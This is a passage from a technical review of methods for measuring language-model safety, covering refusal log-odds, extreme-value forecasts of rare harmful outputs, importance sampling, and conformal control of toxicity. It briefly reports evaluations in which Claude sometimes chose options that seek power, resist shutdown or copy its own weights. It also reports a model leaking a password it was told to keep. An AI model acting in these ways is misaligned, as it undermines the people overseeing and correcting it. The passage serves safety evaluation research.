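The metric fits models that either refuse or comply. OpenAI's 2025 paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes training that rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within a safety policy. If asked how a nerve agent works, such a model might explain the symptoms and treatment but leave out how to make the agent. Its reply could be harmless even if it opened with "Nerve agents" rather than a refusal token.

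Suppose one version of a model opens 95% of its replies to such a question with a refusal, and 2% of its replies are harmful. The next version opens 40% with a refusal and gives safe partial answers in most other cases, and 0.5% of its replies are harmful. The refusal log-odds fall from 2.9 to −0.4, which looks like a serious loss of safety, even though the share of harmful replies falls by three quarters. The log-odds can also make a model look safer than it is, if a reply begins "I can't give exact amounts" and then reveals too much.

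Human or automated labels can account for partial answers more easily than a list of tokens can. Wang and colleagues, for instance, count a reply that redirects the user to something safe as a refusal, as long as it gives no usable harmful help. But judging whether a reply gives such help requires the whole reply.

When a model reasons before answering, its first token begins the reasoning, so a word such as "Okay" there is weak evidence of whether the final answer will be a refusal. The evaluator can let the model finish reasoning and measure the log-odds at the start of the answer, but the result then depends on the particular reasoning the model produced. Estimating the overall probability of refusal requires sampling the reasoning many times.

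The evaluator also has to average probabilities rather than log-odds. Suppose that nine of ten reasoning samples lead to refusal log-odds of 8 and the tenth leads to −2. The average log-odds of 7 correspond to 0.09% of answers opening without a refusal, but the true share is 8.8%, almost all of it from the tenth sample. Averaging log-odds over a set of prompts and converting the result into a rate causes the same error, since a few prompts that the model readily answers can account for nearly all the failures.

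Most of the evidence on first tokens doesn't address this problem because the researchers switched off reasoning. Epifantsev and colleagues did this in Qwen3-8B, and Howard and colleagues did it in the models they tested that have a reasoning mode.

### Comparing versions of one model

Refusal log-odds are most useful for comparing many variants of one model with little compute, because each prompt needs only one forward pass, a single run of the model over the prompt. Arditi and colleagues used the metric to screen directions in a model's activations for their effect on refusal, with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. For a model with 32 layers and five candidate positions, testing all 160 directions takes 10,240 forward passes. Generating answers of up to 512 tokens, the limit in their final evaluation, could take more than five million passes.

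The metric also detects changes that would be hard to see in sampled answers. In a batch of 100 replies, all would open with refusals about half the time at log-odds of 5 and 97% of the time at log-odds of 8. An evaluator who saw 100 refusal openings from each of two versions with these log-odds couldn't tell them apart, although the second is twenty times less likely to open some other way. Estimating the 0.67% share of non-refusal openings at log-odds of 5 with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take nearly 15,000 samples.

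An evaluator with access to a model's activations can get more information from a single pass than the probability of one token. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would refuse. Its AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996 on all seven models. The test was fairly easy because half of the prompts were plainly harmful and half were benign. The researchers had also used the same validation prompts to choose the layer. They trained the classifier on WildGuard's refusal labels, so it predicts refusal rather than harm.

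Comparisons between versions are only meaningful if the prompts, their formatting and the refusal tokens stay the same. The tokens also have to match how both versions begin their refusals. If a new version begins with "Sorry" instead of "I", the log-odds will drop even if it refuses just as often. Reading a few dozen complete replies from each version would reveal such a change.

Wang and colleagues' results also show that comparing models on plain requests can mislead. The ordinary fine-tuned version of their middle-sized model refused 232 of the 296 plain requests, slightly more than the 227 refused by the other fine-tuned version. With emotional appeals added, the ordinary version refused only 194, while the other refused 237. They recorded refusals but not log-odds, so we don't know whether the ordinary version's log-odds on the plain requests were already lower than the other version's.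 Computing log-odds for the requests with appeals as well would have taken only 296 more forward passes per version.

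## Forecasting rare failures from elicitation probabilities

Refusal log-odds describe how a reply is likely to open. An evaluator can measure the outcome more directly by sampling many complete replies to one prompt. The share that show the unwanted behaviour estimates the prompt's elicitation probability, p. A safety test may include a thousand prompts, while a deployed model answers billions of queries a day, so a test with no failures reveals little about the worst prompts in deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, measure p on a few hundred prompts and forecast the highest values that would occur among tens of thousands.

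If the score is p, the probability that a sampled reply to a prompt shows the behaviour, its link to the outcome holds by definition. When p is 0.01, one sampled reply in a hundred shows the behaviour on average, whichever model writes it. So g(p) = p, and the failure rate is the average of p over all prompts. As long as the evaluator recognises the behaviour correctly, they don't need labels to show that this link is monotone or stable. But nobody has measured p for the prompts outside the test.

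### Three measures of risk in deployment

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment with n prompts:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

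Two systems with the same average failure rate of about 0.01% can differ widely on these measures. If each of 10,000 prompts has a 0.0001 probability of producing a failure, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 0.5 is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one prompt has a 0.9 probability and the other 9,999 never produce a failure, the worst-query risk and the aggregate risk are both 90%, and the behaviour frequency is 0.01%.

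Behaviour frequency corresponds to the flagged share in the two-term bound, and the miss rate m(τ) is the average of p over prompts at or below the threshold τ. A model can still fail when its behaviour frequency is zero. For example, if every prompt has p = 0.0001 and τ is higher than that, m(τ) is 0.01%, which is the entire failure rate.

### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability into an elicitation score,

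ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A p of 0.0006 gives a ψ of about −2.0, 0.1 gives −0.83, 0.5 gives 0.37 and 0.99 gives 4.6. The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so an extrapolated score never converts to a probability above 1.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws approaches one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which the share of prompts scoring above ψ is

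S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)).

For high scores, e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is very small. Since 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε when ε is small, S(ψ) is close to e^(−(ψ − μ)/β), and taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a = −1/β and b = μ/β.

The scores themselves don't have to follow a Gumbel distribution. The upper tail is still approximately straight if only their maxima do.

Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Then ln(1/n) = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

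Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

The paper prints b with the opposite sign in this last step. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the form shown here. Q(n) converts back to an elicitation probability of exp(−e^(−Q(n))).

To find a and b, Jones and colleagues fit a line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Suppose that a set of 1,000 prompts gives a = −4 and b = −14.9. Then

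Q(1,000) = −(6.91 − 14.9) / (−4) = −2.00, so p is about 0.0006;

Q(100,000) = −(11.51 − 14.9) / (−4) = −0.85, so p is about 0.10.

An evaluator whose worst prompt fails about once in 1,600 samples would therefore forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts fails about once in ten samples. The line is equivalent to a power law in which −ln p is proportional to n^(1/a). With a = −4, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, n, divides −ln p by 1.78.

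The same line gives the behaviour frequency. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to ψ = 0.37, where ln S is −16.4, so about one prompt in 13 million would have an elicitation probability above 0.5. To estimate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing elicitation probabilities at random. They use the forecast for the top 1/m of the distribution, where m is the size of the evaluation set, and the measured values for the rest.

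The ten highest of 1,000 scores span frequencies from about 1 in 100 prompts to 1 in 1,000, which is one order of magnitude. A forecast for 100,000 prompts extends the line two orders of magnitude beyond those scores, and a forecast for a billion extends it six.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concern requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Jones and colleagues divided these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. For comparison, they made log-normal forecasts, which fit a normal curve to all the scores and extrapolate from it.

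A second set of experiments covered misaligned actions. Claude answered multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, resisting shutdown or moving its own weights elsewhere. The prompts were 100,000 system prompts, which are the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation. Here p was the probability that Claude chose the misaligned option.

The table gives the average size of the error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

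| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For worst-query risk on the dangerous substances, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives the result for one favourable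 combination, in which 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

Increasing the evaluation set from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the Gumbel-tail error for worst-query risk by 0.68 but the log-normal error by only 0.08, probably because the ten highest of 1,000 scores lie further out in the tail.

The forecasts also depended heavily on which prompts happened to be in the evaluation set. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts of behaviour frequency from many sets, the error of the Gumbel-tail forecasts fell from 0.80 to 0.38, while that of the log-normal forecasts hardly changed. A developer with only one evaluation set can't average out this error.

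The errors for misaligned actions are very low partly because, on some questions, system prompts in the evaluation set already led the model to choose the misaligned option. On questions where no p in the evaluation set exceeded 0.5, the error for worst-query risk rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations, and the WMDP results in the previous section support this.

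### The proxies behind the probabilities

The link between p and harm holds by definition only if p is the probability of a harmful reply. In most of their experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues instead used proxies that take less compute. One was the probability that the model would produce a particular sentence containing the harmful information, which takes a single forward pass to compute. Another was the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete replies and counted those that contained the key word anywhere.

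The probability of a fixed sentence covers only one wording. If that sentence makes up 1% of a prompt's harmful replies, a measured probability of 0.0006 corresponds to a 6% chance of a harmful reply. This share probably varies between prompts, so the prompts with the highest measured probability may not be the most dangerous. The key-word probability is usually higher, but it applies when the user can write the start of the model's reply. Searching sampled replies for the key word finds other wordings, but it also counts refusals that mention the word and misses harmful answers that don't use it.

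The errors in the table don't show any of this, because they come from comparing a proxy's forecast value with its later measured value. A forecast could be within a few per cent of the measured proxy and still be far from the actual risk of harm.

The experiment with sampled replies came closest to measuring harm. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku, up to 10,000 deployment prompts, and 100 or 500 replies per prompt. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The error was 0.47 under the assumption that the worst deployment prompt would be no worse than the worst evaluation prompt. But the probabilities in this experiment were much higher than in the others, which leaves less room for large errors on a logarithmic scale.

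Sampling also inflates the highest values. If all 10,000 prompts had a p of exactly 1% and the evaluator sampled 100 replies to each, the highest observed share would be about 6% or 7%. The forecast and the measured maximum both include this inflation, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

Schwarzer and Niekum measured how much harm a first-token proxy can miss. They gave models a password, told them never to reveal it, and scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with the password. One model revealed the password in 388 of 8,064 longer sampled replies. In 170 of those 388 (44%), the password appeared only after the first token, so the proxy missed it.

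In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed sentence with a judge that rates whole replies. They sampled 10,000 replies to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With repeated sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. However, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would add many requests to that total, and Angell and colleagues name judge error as a limitation.

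### Producing rare failures instead of extrapolating

Sampling 10,000 replies per prompt is too expensive for most evaluations. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, which draws replies from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one:

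p = average of [P_original(reply) / P_altered(reply)] × h(reply),

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model, it counts as one thousandth of a failure. This gives an unbiased estimate of p, as long as the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can. It matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 were enough to estimate values of p around 0.0001. Ordinary sampling would usually find no failure at all in 500 replies. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators often can't use it.

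Before Jones and colleagues' work, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) involved the same choice between importance sampling and extrapolation. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would make a model output one particular token. The models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most likely token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model.

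Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation from the model's logits, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, and Wu and Hilton were interested in extrapolation because it might still work when that search fails. Schwarzer and Niekum's reason to extrapolate is that deliberately producing many severe failures can be dangerous even during a test.

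In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures in steps. They start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe outputs, and use them to generate more prompts whose outputs are at least as severe. They repeat this until enough outputs reach the target severity, then multiply the shares kept at each step by the share of the final set that reaches the target. If 10% are kept at each of three steps and 20% of the final set reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%.

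Eshra and colleagues tested the method on excessively long and repetitive replies, whose severity a program can calculate directly. They drew the prompts from an artificial distribution based on another model's vocabulary. They say the resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often users would encounter the behaviour.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) develops a similar stepwise method for Wu and Hilton's problem and criticises how they measured accuracy. Their measure is undefined when a method estimates a probability of zero. They avoided this by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know in practice.

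### From a forecast to an upper bound

The worst query's risk will exceed its forecast more often than not, even if the line is exactly right. Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, so the probability that at least one of n prompts exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63% for large n. In the example, the worst of 100,000 prompts would have a p above 0.10 in nearly two out of three deployments.

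To get a limit that holds in 95% of deployments, the evaluator must read the line at a share of 1 − 0.95^(1/n), or about one prompt in 19.5n. With n = 100,000, that share is one prompt in 1.95 million, and the line gives p = 0.33 there.

This limit treats a and b as known, but they are estimated from only ten scores. If the tail is exactly straight, the gaps between those scores determine 1/a with a standard error of about a third of its value. If the line still gave the same value at 1 in 1,000, a slope of −3 instead of −4 would raise the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 prompt from 0.10 to 0.20, and a slope of −6 would lower it to 0.03. A confidence bound would have to include this uncertainty, but Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

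In their experiments, the measured worst case exceeded the forecast 34% of the time, compared with the 63% expected from an exact line, so their forecasts were mostly higher than an exact line would have given. One explanation, from Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis, is that noise alone makes the forecast too high on average when the line comes from ten scores. They warn against relying on this overestimate as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of scores, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail.

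In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) note that neither Jones and colleagues nor Wu and Hilton give guarantees for their estimates. Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate bounds on p for a single prompt. Clopper–Pearson intervals also give a lower bound, but it is zero if no sampled reply is harmful.

Their own method gives a lower bound on p without sampling error. It searches the possible replies for harmful ones and adds up the exact probabilities the model assigns to those it finds. The total can't exceed p unless the classifier wrongly labels a harmless reply as harmful. The bound can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe, because the search may have missed other harmful replies. A bound for one prompt also doesn't cover untested prompts, which Jones and colleagues' forecast was designed for.

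### Rare kinds of prompt and changing users

The straight-line forecast can also fail because the tail bends. The forecast is too low if very high scores are more common than a straight tail implies, and too high if they are less common. The tail can depart further from the line over a longer extrapolation. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most about a thousand times as large as the evaluation set, so their results don't establish that the tail stays straight for deployments of billions of prompts.

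Some kinds of prompt may be missing from the evaluation set. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an attack that works half the time. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompts, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. The ten highest evaluation scores could lie on a straight line and give a forecast of 0.10, even though the true worst-query risk is at least 0.5. Fitting a different curve wouldn't help, because the scores contain no information about the missing attack.

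Forecasts can also be too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was too low by a factor of about 60.

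In these tests, the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues also assume this and don't test what happens when the distributions differ. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two score distributions can be almost identical by common measures of distance but have arbitrarily different worst cases in a large enough deployment. The difference can come from two prompts in n, which hardly affect an average but determine the maximum. An evaluator therefore can't justify the forecast by showing that the test prompts resemble real ones on the whole.

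An upper limit on how much more common high-scoring prompts are in deployment than in the evaluation distribution would be more useful. If that limit is a factor of ρ, the evaluator can calculate the forecast for ρn prompts instead of n. With ρ = 10, the forecast for 100,000 prompts in the example rises from 0.10 to 0.27. Schwarzer and Niekum note that the forecast is still not a confidence bound, and the evaluator needs some reason to believe the value of ρ.

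Small differences in wording can change p a lot. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated p rose from 0.0002 for the original to 0.45 for the most harmful rewording. They found that estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70% well. But a random split puts versions of almost every request in both groups, which makes this easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

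Users who adapt to the model break the assumption of independent prompts. Someone who finds the 1-in-100,000 prompt with p = 0.10 can send it 20 times, which gives an 88% chance of at least one failure. If the user shares the prompt and its frequency rises to one in 1,000, its contribution to the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, although the model and the prompt's p haven't changed. Attackers can also keep revising a prompt to raise p, and may reach values that random sampling from the original distribution would almost never produce.

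Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment with the prompts users are sending. This would keep the evaluation set current and let the developer check whether the highest scores still follow the line, but the set would include a new attack only after users had begun to send it.

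## Conformal control of human-rated toxicity through a machine score

A developer can withhold responses that score badly and bound the harm in the rest, whereas forecasting only estimates how often an unchanged system will fail. Chen and colleagues do this for toxicity. People rate a sample of responses in advance, but only a machine score is available in deployment. The method sets a threshold on the machine score so that the human ratings of the worst responses stay, on average, under a preset limit.

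### From two ratings to a filtered model

Each response y has a human rating r(y), for example the average of several annotators' toxicity ratings, and a machine score r_m(y). A refusal has a human rating of zero. For every prompt x in the calibration set, the model writes several candidate responses, and people rate all of them. At a threshold τ (λ in the paper), the filtered model may use only candidates that score below τ, and it declines to answer if there are none. Each prompt gets the rating of its worst remaining candidate:

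r_τ(x) = the highest r(y) among candidates with r_m(y) < τ, or 0 if none remain.

Suppose a prompt has three candidates with machine scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and human ratings of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. At τ = 0.2, only the first remains, so r_τ, the highest human rating among the remaining candidates, is 0.2. It rises to 0.7 at τ = 0.5 and is still 0.7 at τ = 0.9. The machine ranks these candidates badly, giving its highest score to the one people find least toxic. But r_τ never falls as τ rises, because a higher threshold can only add candidates. The method needs this property, but it doesn't need human ratings to rise with machine scores. The filtered model may also choose any remaining candidate, because none has a rating above r_τ.

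### Measuring the tail

The average rating can be low even when a few responses are very toxic, so Chen and colleagues control the tail of the rating distribution. For a level β, the value at risk (VaR) is the rating that a share β of prompts doesn't exceed. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average rating over the worst 1 − β share of prompts.

Suppose that 90 of 100 prompts have a rating of 0.05, six have 0.3 and four have 0.9. The average is 0.099. With β = 0.9, the VaR is 0.05 and the CVaR is

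(6 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.54.

If the ten worst ratings were all 1, the VaR would still be 0.05, but the CVaR would be 1.

### Choosing the threshold

Conformal risk control is a family of methods that use labelled data to set a threshold that keeps a loss under a limit, without assuming a particular shape for the distribution. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, do this for average losses. With thresholds arranged so that higher ones are more permissive, each labelled item has a loss L(τ) between 0 and B that never falls as τ rises. The method picks the highest τ for which

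(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next item is then at most α, provided that the n labelled items and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 items is equally likely. The new item is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so if the developer could see all their losses and chose τ to keep the average at or below α, the new item's expected loss would also be at most α. Since the new loss is unknown, the formula uses its maximum, B, which can make the threshold stricter but never looser.

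With B = 1 and a limit of 0.1%, conformal risk control needs at least 999 labelled items, even if none shows any loss. The success-run theorem requires 2,995, but it gives a stronger guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the expectation in conformal risk control is taken over the calibration data as well as the new item. An individual calibration set can therefore produce a threshold with a risk above α. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the expected share of polyp pixels that a medical image model missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so it was probably above 10% in many of them.

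A developer with only one calibration set may prefer a guarantee that the risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. Such a guarantee fails only if the calibration set is unlucky, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) achieves this for average losses by calculating an upper confidence bound at each threshold. Chen and colleagues extend the approach to tail measures. For 95% confidence, their bound is

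CVaR in the calibration set + 1.645 × σ̂ / √n.

To get σ̂, they raise every rating below the VaR to the VaR, take the standard deviation and divide it by 1 − β. In the example with 100 prompts, σ̂ is about 1.74, so the margin is 0.29 and the upper bound is 0.83. With 10,000 prompts in the same proportions, the bound would be 0.57.

The method chooses the highest τ for which this bound is at most α at τ and at every lower threshold. Trying many thresholds doesn't require a further correction, because the true tail risk rises with τ and crosses α at one point, τ*. The chosen threshold can be too high only if the upper bound at τ* is too low, which happens with probability close to δ in a large sample.

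### The guarantee and its assumptions

With τ̂ for the chosen threshold, the theorem states that

lim inf (n → ∞) P(CVaR_β at τ̂ ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability refers to the draw of the calibration set. With δ = 0.05, about 95% of large calibration sets would give a threshold that meets the limit. This does not mean that 95% of responses are safe. Chen and colleagues promise finite-sample guarantees in their introduction, but this theorem holds only as the calibration set's size goes to infinity. They also test two versions that have finite-sample guarantees. Both follow an earlier method, *Quantile Risk Control* (2022), and bound all the quantiles of the ratings at once, one with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality and the other with Berk–Jones statistics.

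All three versions assume that the calibration prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment, which is slightly stronger than exchangeability. The machine scorer must also have been trained on other data. The theorem assumes nothing about how the language model works or how accurate the scorer is, but the model and the scorer must stay the same after calibration. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) assumes exchangeable data and also holds the model fixed.

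A random sample of real traffic would satisfy the assumption about prompts at the time the developer collects it. The filter can then change the traffic, for instance if users reword blocked requests. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows how much this assumption can matter. Kotte set thresholds for tasks such as question answering and extracting names from text. When Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and used it on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. In these tests, the model's unfiltered error rate was above the target, so meeting the target required filtering.

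### What poor ranking costs

The guarantee holds even if the score is badly calibrated, because the method uses only the order of the scores. A bad ranking changes which responses pass, but people have rated those responses, so the bound accounts for any harm the scorer missed.

If the scorer ranks responses badly, the filtered model declines more often. In the earlier example of 100 prompts with one candidate each, suppose the limit on the CVaR is 0.2. With a perfect ranking, and ignoring the margin for sampling error, the filter has to withhold only the four responses rated 0.9. The ten worst ratings are then six of 0.3 and four of 0.05, which average 0.2. With random scores, the filter would have to withhold about 69% of all responses to reach the same limit.

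If the scorer gave its lowest scores to the four most toxic responses in every 100, the filtered model could answer only about 2% of prompts, and all of its answers would have a rating of 0.9. The guarantee would still hold, because every refusal counts as a zero. Kotte instead limits the average loss among the answers the model actually gives, which rules out this outcome. The model then has to withhold at least

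(μ − α) / (M − α)

of its answers, where μ is the average loss before filtering and M is the largest possible loss. For a model with 72 billion parameters that extracts names from news text, μ was 0.24, so a target of 0.10 meant withholding at least 15.6% of answers. No score can avoid this minimum, and a score that ranks errors badly adds to it.

The developer can reduce refusals by sampling again until a response scores below the threshold. If a share q of the model's responses to a prompt pass, this takes 1/q samples on average. If q is 0.9 for half of the prompts and 0.1 for the others, the average is (1.1 + 10) / 2, or about 5.6 samples per prompt, and most of the samples are for prompts where few responses pass. Sampling also has to stop after the same number of candidates as in calibration. Otherwise the model will eventually answer prompts that were counted as refusals in calibration,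 with responses that the ratings don't cover.

### The toxicity experiments

Chen and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing whether models produce toxic text, and had LLaMA 2 7B write 40 responses to each. After removing similar and low-quality responses, they kept up to 32 per prompt. They used 60% of the prompts to set the threshold and 40% to test it. They set limits on the CVaR from 0.15 to 0.35 and used β values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

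The "human" ratings of these responses came from Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, rather than from people. For the machine scores, Chen and colleagues made three scorers by retraining Detoxify on biased samples that contained only the most and least toxic comments from a public dataset. The three scorers' rank correlations with the original Detoxify were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78.

All three versions of the method kept the CVaR on the test prompts within the limit. The version with the normal approximation came closest to the limit and needed the fewest samples per answer. Its advantage grew as β rose. The number of samples fell as the rank correlation increased.

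These results support the calculations but don't test the main assumption, that calibration and test prompts have the same distribution, because a random split guarantees it. Simulating the ratings also hides how much work it would take to collect them from people. Rating up to 32 responses to each of 6,000 prompts could take 192,000 ratings, or 6,400 hours at two minutes each. Rating one response per prompt would take 6,000 ratings, but the filtered model would then have only one attempt before it had to decline.

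Toxicity was also fairly common in this test. Chen and colleagues calculated that removing the most toxic 10% of responses lowered the tail average to about 0.36, and removing 20% lowered it to about 0.14. Even a scorer that ranked responses perfectly by toxicity would therefore have had to withhold very roughly 10% to 20% of them to meet the limits Chen and colleagues set.

The same team later dropped the assumption of a fixed distribution. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) adjust the threshold after every prompt, lowering it when recent losses are too high and raising it when they are low. The CVaR over all T prompts can exceed the limit by at most a constant divided by √T, even if an adversary chooses the data. The method needs a human rating after each prompt, and it reacts to a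 new attack only after toxic responses have got through. In tests that again used Detoxify in place of human raters, it kept the CVaR close to a limit of 0.1. A fixed threshold calibrated on the first 1,000 samples was so strict that the CVaR stayed well below the limit. The small calibration set may partly explain this, since the 2025 experiments used 6,000 prompts.

### How many labels a tail guarantee needs

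Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the worst 10% of prompts have an average rating (the CVaR) of at most 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the best case, every rating in the calibration set is zero. The true distribution could contain a share p of prompts rated 1, which would make the CVaR p / 0.1. The developer therefore has to rule out values of p above 2%, which takes 149 prompts according to the success-run formula.

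The DKW version needs many more prompts. It allows for a share ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of prompts having the highest possible rating, so its upper bound is never below ε / (1 − β). The table gives the number of prompts needed to meet a limit of 0.2 when every rating is zero.

| Part of the distribution averaged | Success-run formula | DKW version |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 50% | 29 | 185 |
| Worst 10% | 149 | 4,612 |
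| Worst 1% | 1,497 | 461,110 |

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 6,000 calibration prompts were too few for the DKW version at their strictest setting. With β = 0.9, its bound can't fall below 0.175, so the method could meet a limit of 0.15 only by declining every prompt.

The version with the normal approximation has the opposite problem. If ten calibration prompts all have a rating of zero, σ̂ and the upper bound are both zero. But a model whose responses are rated 1 on 10% of prompts and 0 on the rest would produce ten zeros 35% of the time, and its true CVaR at β = 0.9 is 1. The approximation is reasonable only when the calibration set contains many prompts from the tail.

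### From a tail average to a failure rate

A limit on the CVaR also limits the failure rate if harm starts at a known rating h. Let f be the share of prompts that get a response rated h or higher. If α is below h, these responses must all fall within the worst 1 − β, where they contribute at least f × h / (1 − β) to the CVaR. Therefore

f ≤ α(1 − β) / h.

With a harm threshold of h = 0.5, the strictest setting in the experiments (α = 0.15, β = 0.9) limits the failure rate to 3%, and the loosest (α = 0.35, β = 0.5) limits it to 35%. If the threshold were 0.1, none of the settings would limit the failure rate, because every response could be rated 0.1 without breaking the guarantee.

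Average human ratings have no such cut-off. A rating of 0.2 could mean that two annotators in ten found a response very toxic, or that all ten found it slightly toxic. Refusals also count as harmless in f, so if the filtered model answers only a third of prompts, a 3% limit over all prompts allows up to 9% of its answers to be harmful.

Unlike a failure rate, the CVaR measures severity. If 2% of prompts get harmful responses and all other ratings are zero, the CVaR at β = 0.9 is 0.1 when the harmful responses are rated 0.5, and 0.2 when they are rated 1. With yes-or-no ratings, the CVaR no longer reflects severity, and for failure rates up to 1 − β it equals the failure rate divided by 1 − β. Limiting the average of the worst 1% to 0.2 is then the same as limiting the failure rate to 0.2%, and it takes the same 1,497 labels as a direct count. Those labels also give the developer a threshold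 that can filter later responses without further ratings, as long as the distribution stays the same.

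## Carrying a calibration over to a new system

A threshold or calibration curve from one version of a model is valid for the next only if each score still corresponds to the same probability of harm. Medical researchers make a similar assumption when they judge a drug by a measurement such as an electrocardiogram rather than by its effect on deaths. Since the 1980s, they have studied how that assumption fails.

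### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, drugs improved a surrogate outcome, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, but patients taking them died at a higher rate than patients on placebo. Doctors had expected that suppressing these heartbeats would prevent sudden deaths. The trial randomly assigned patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress to either a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

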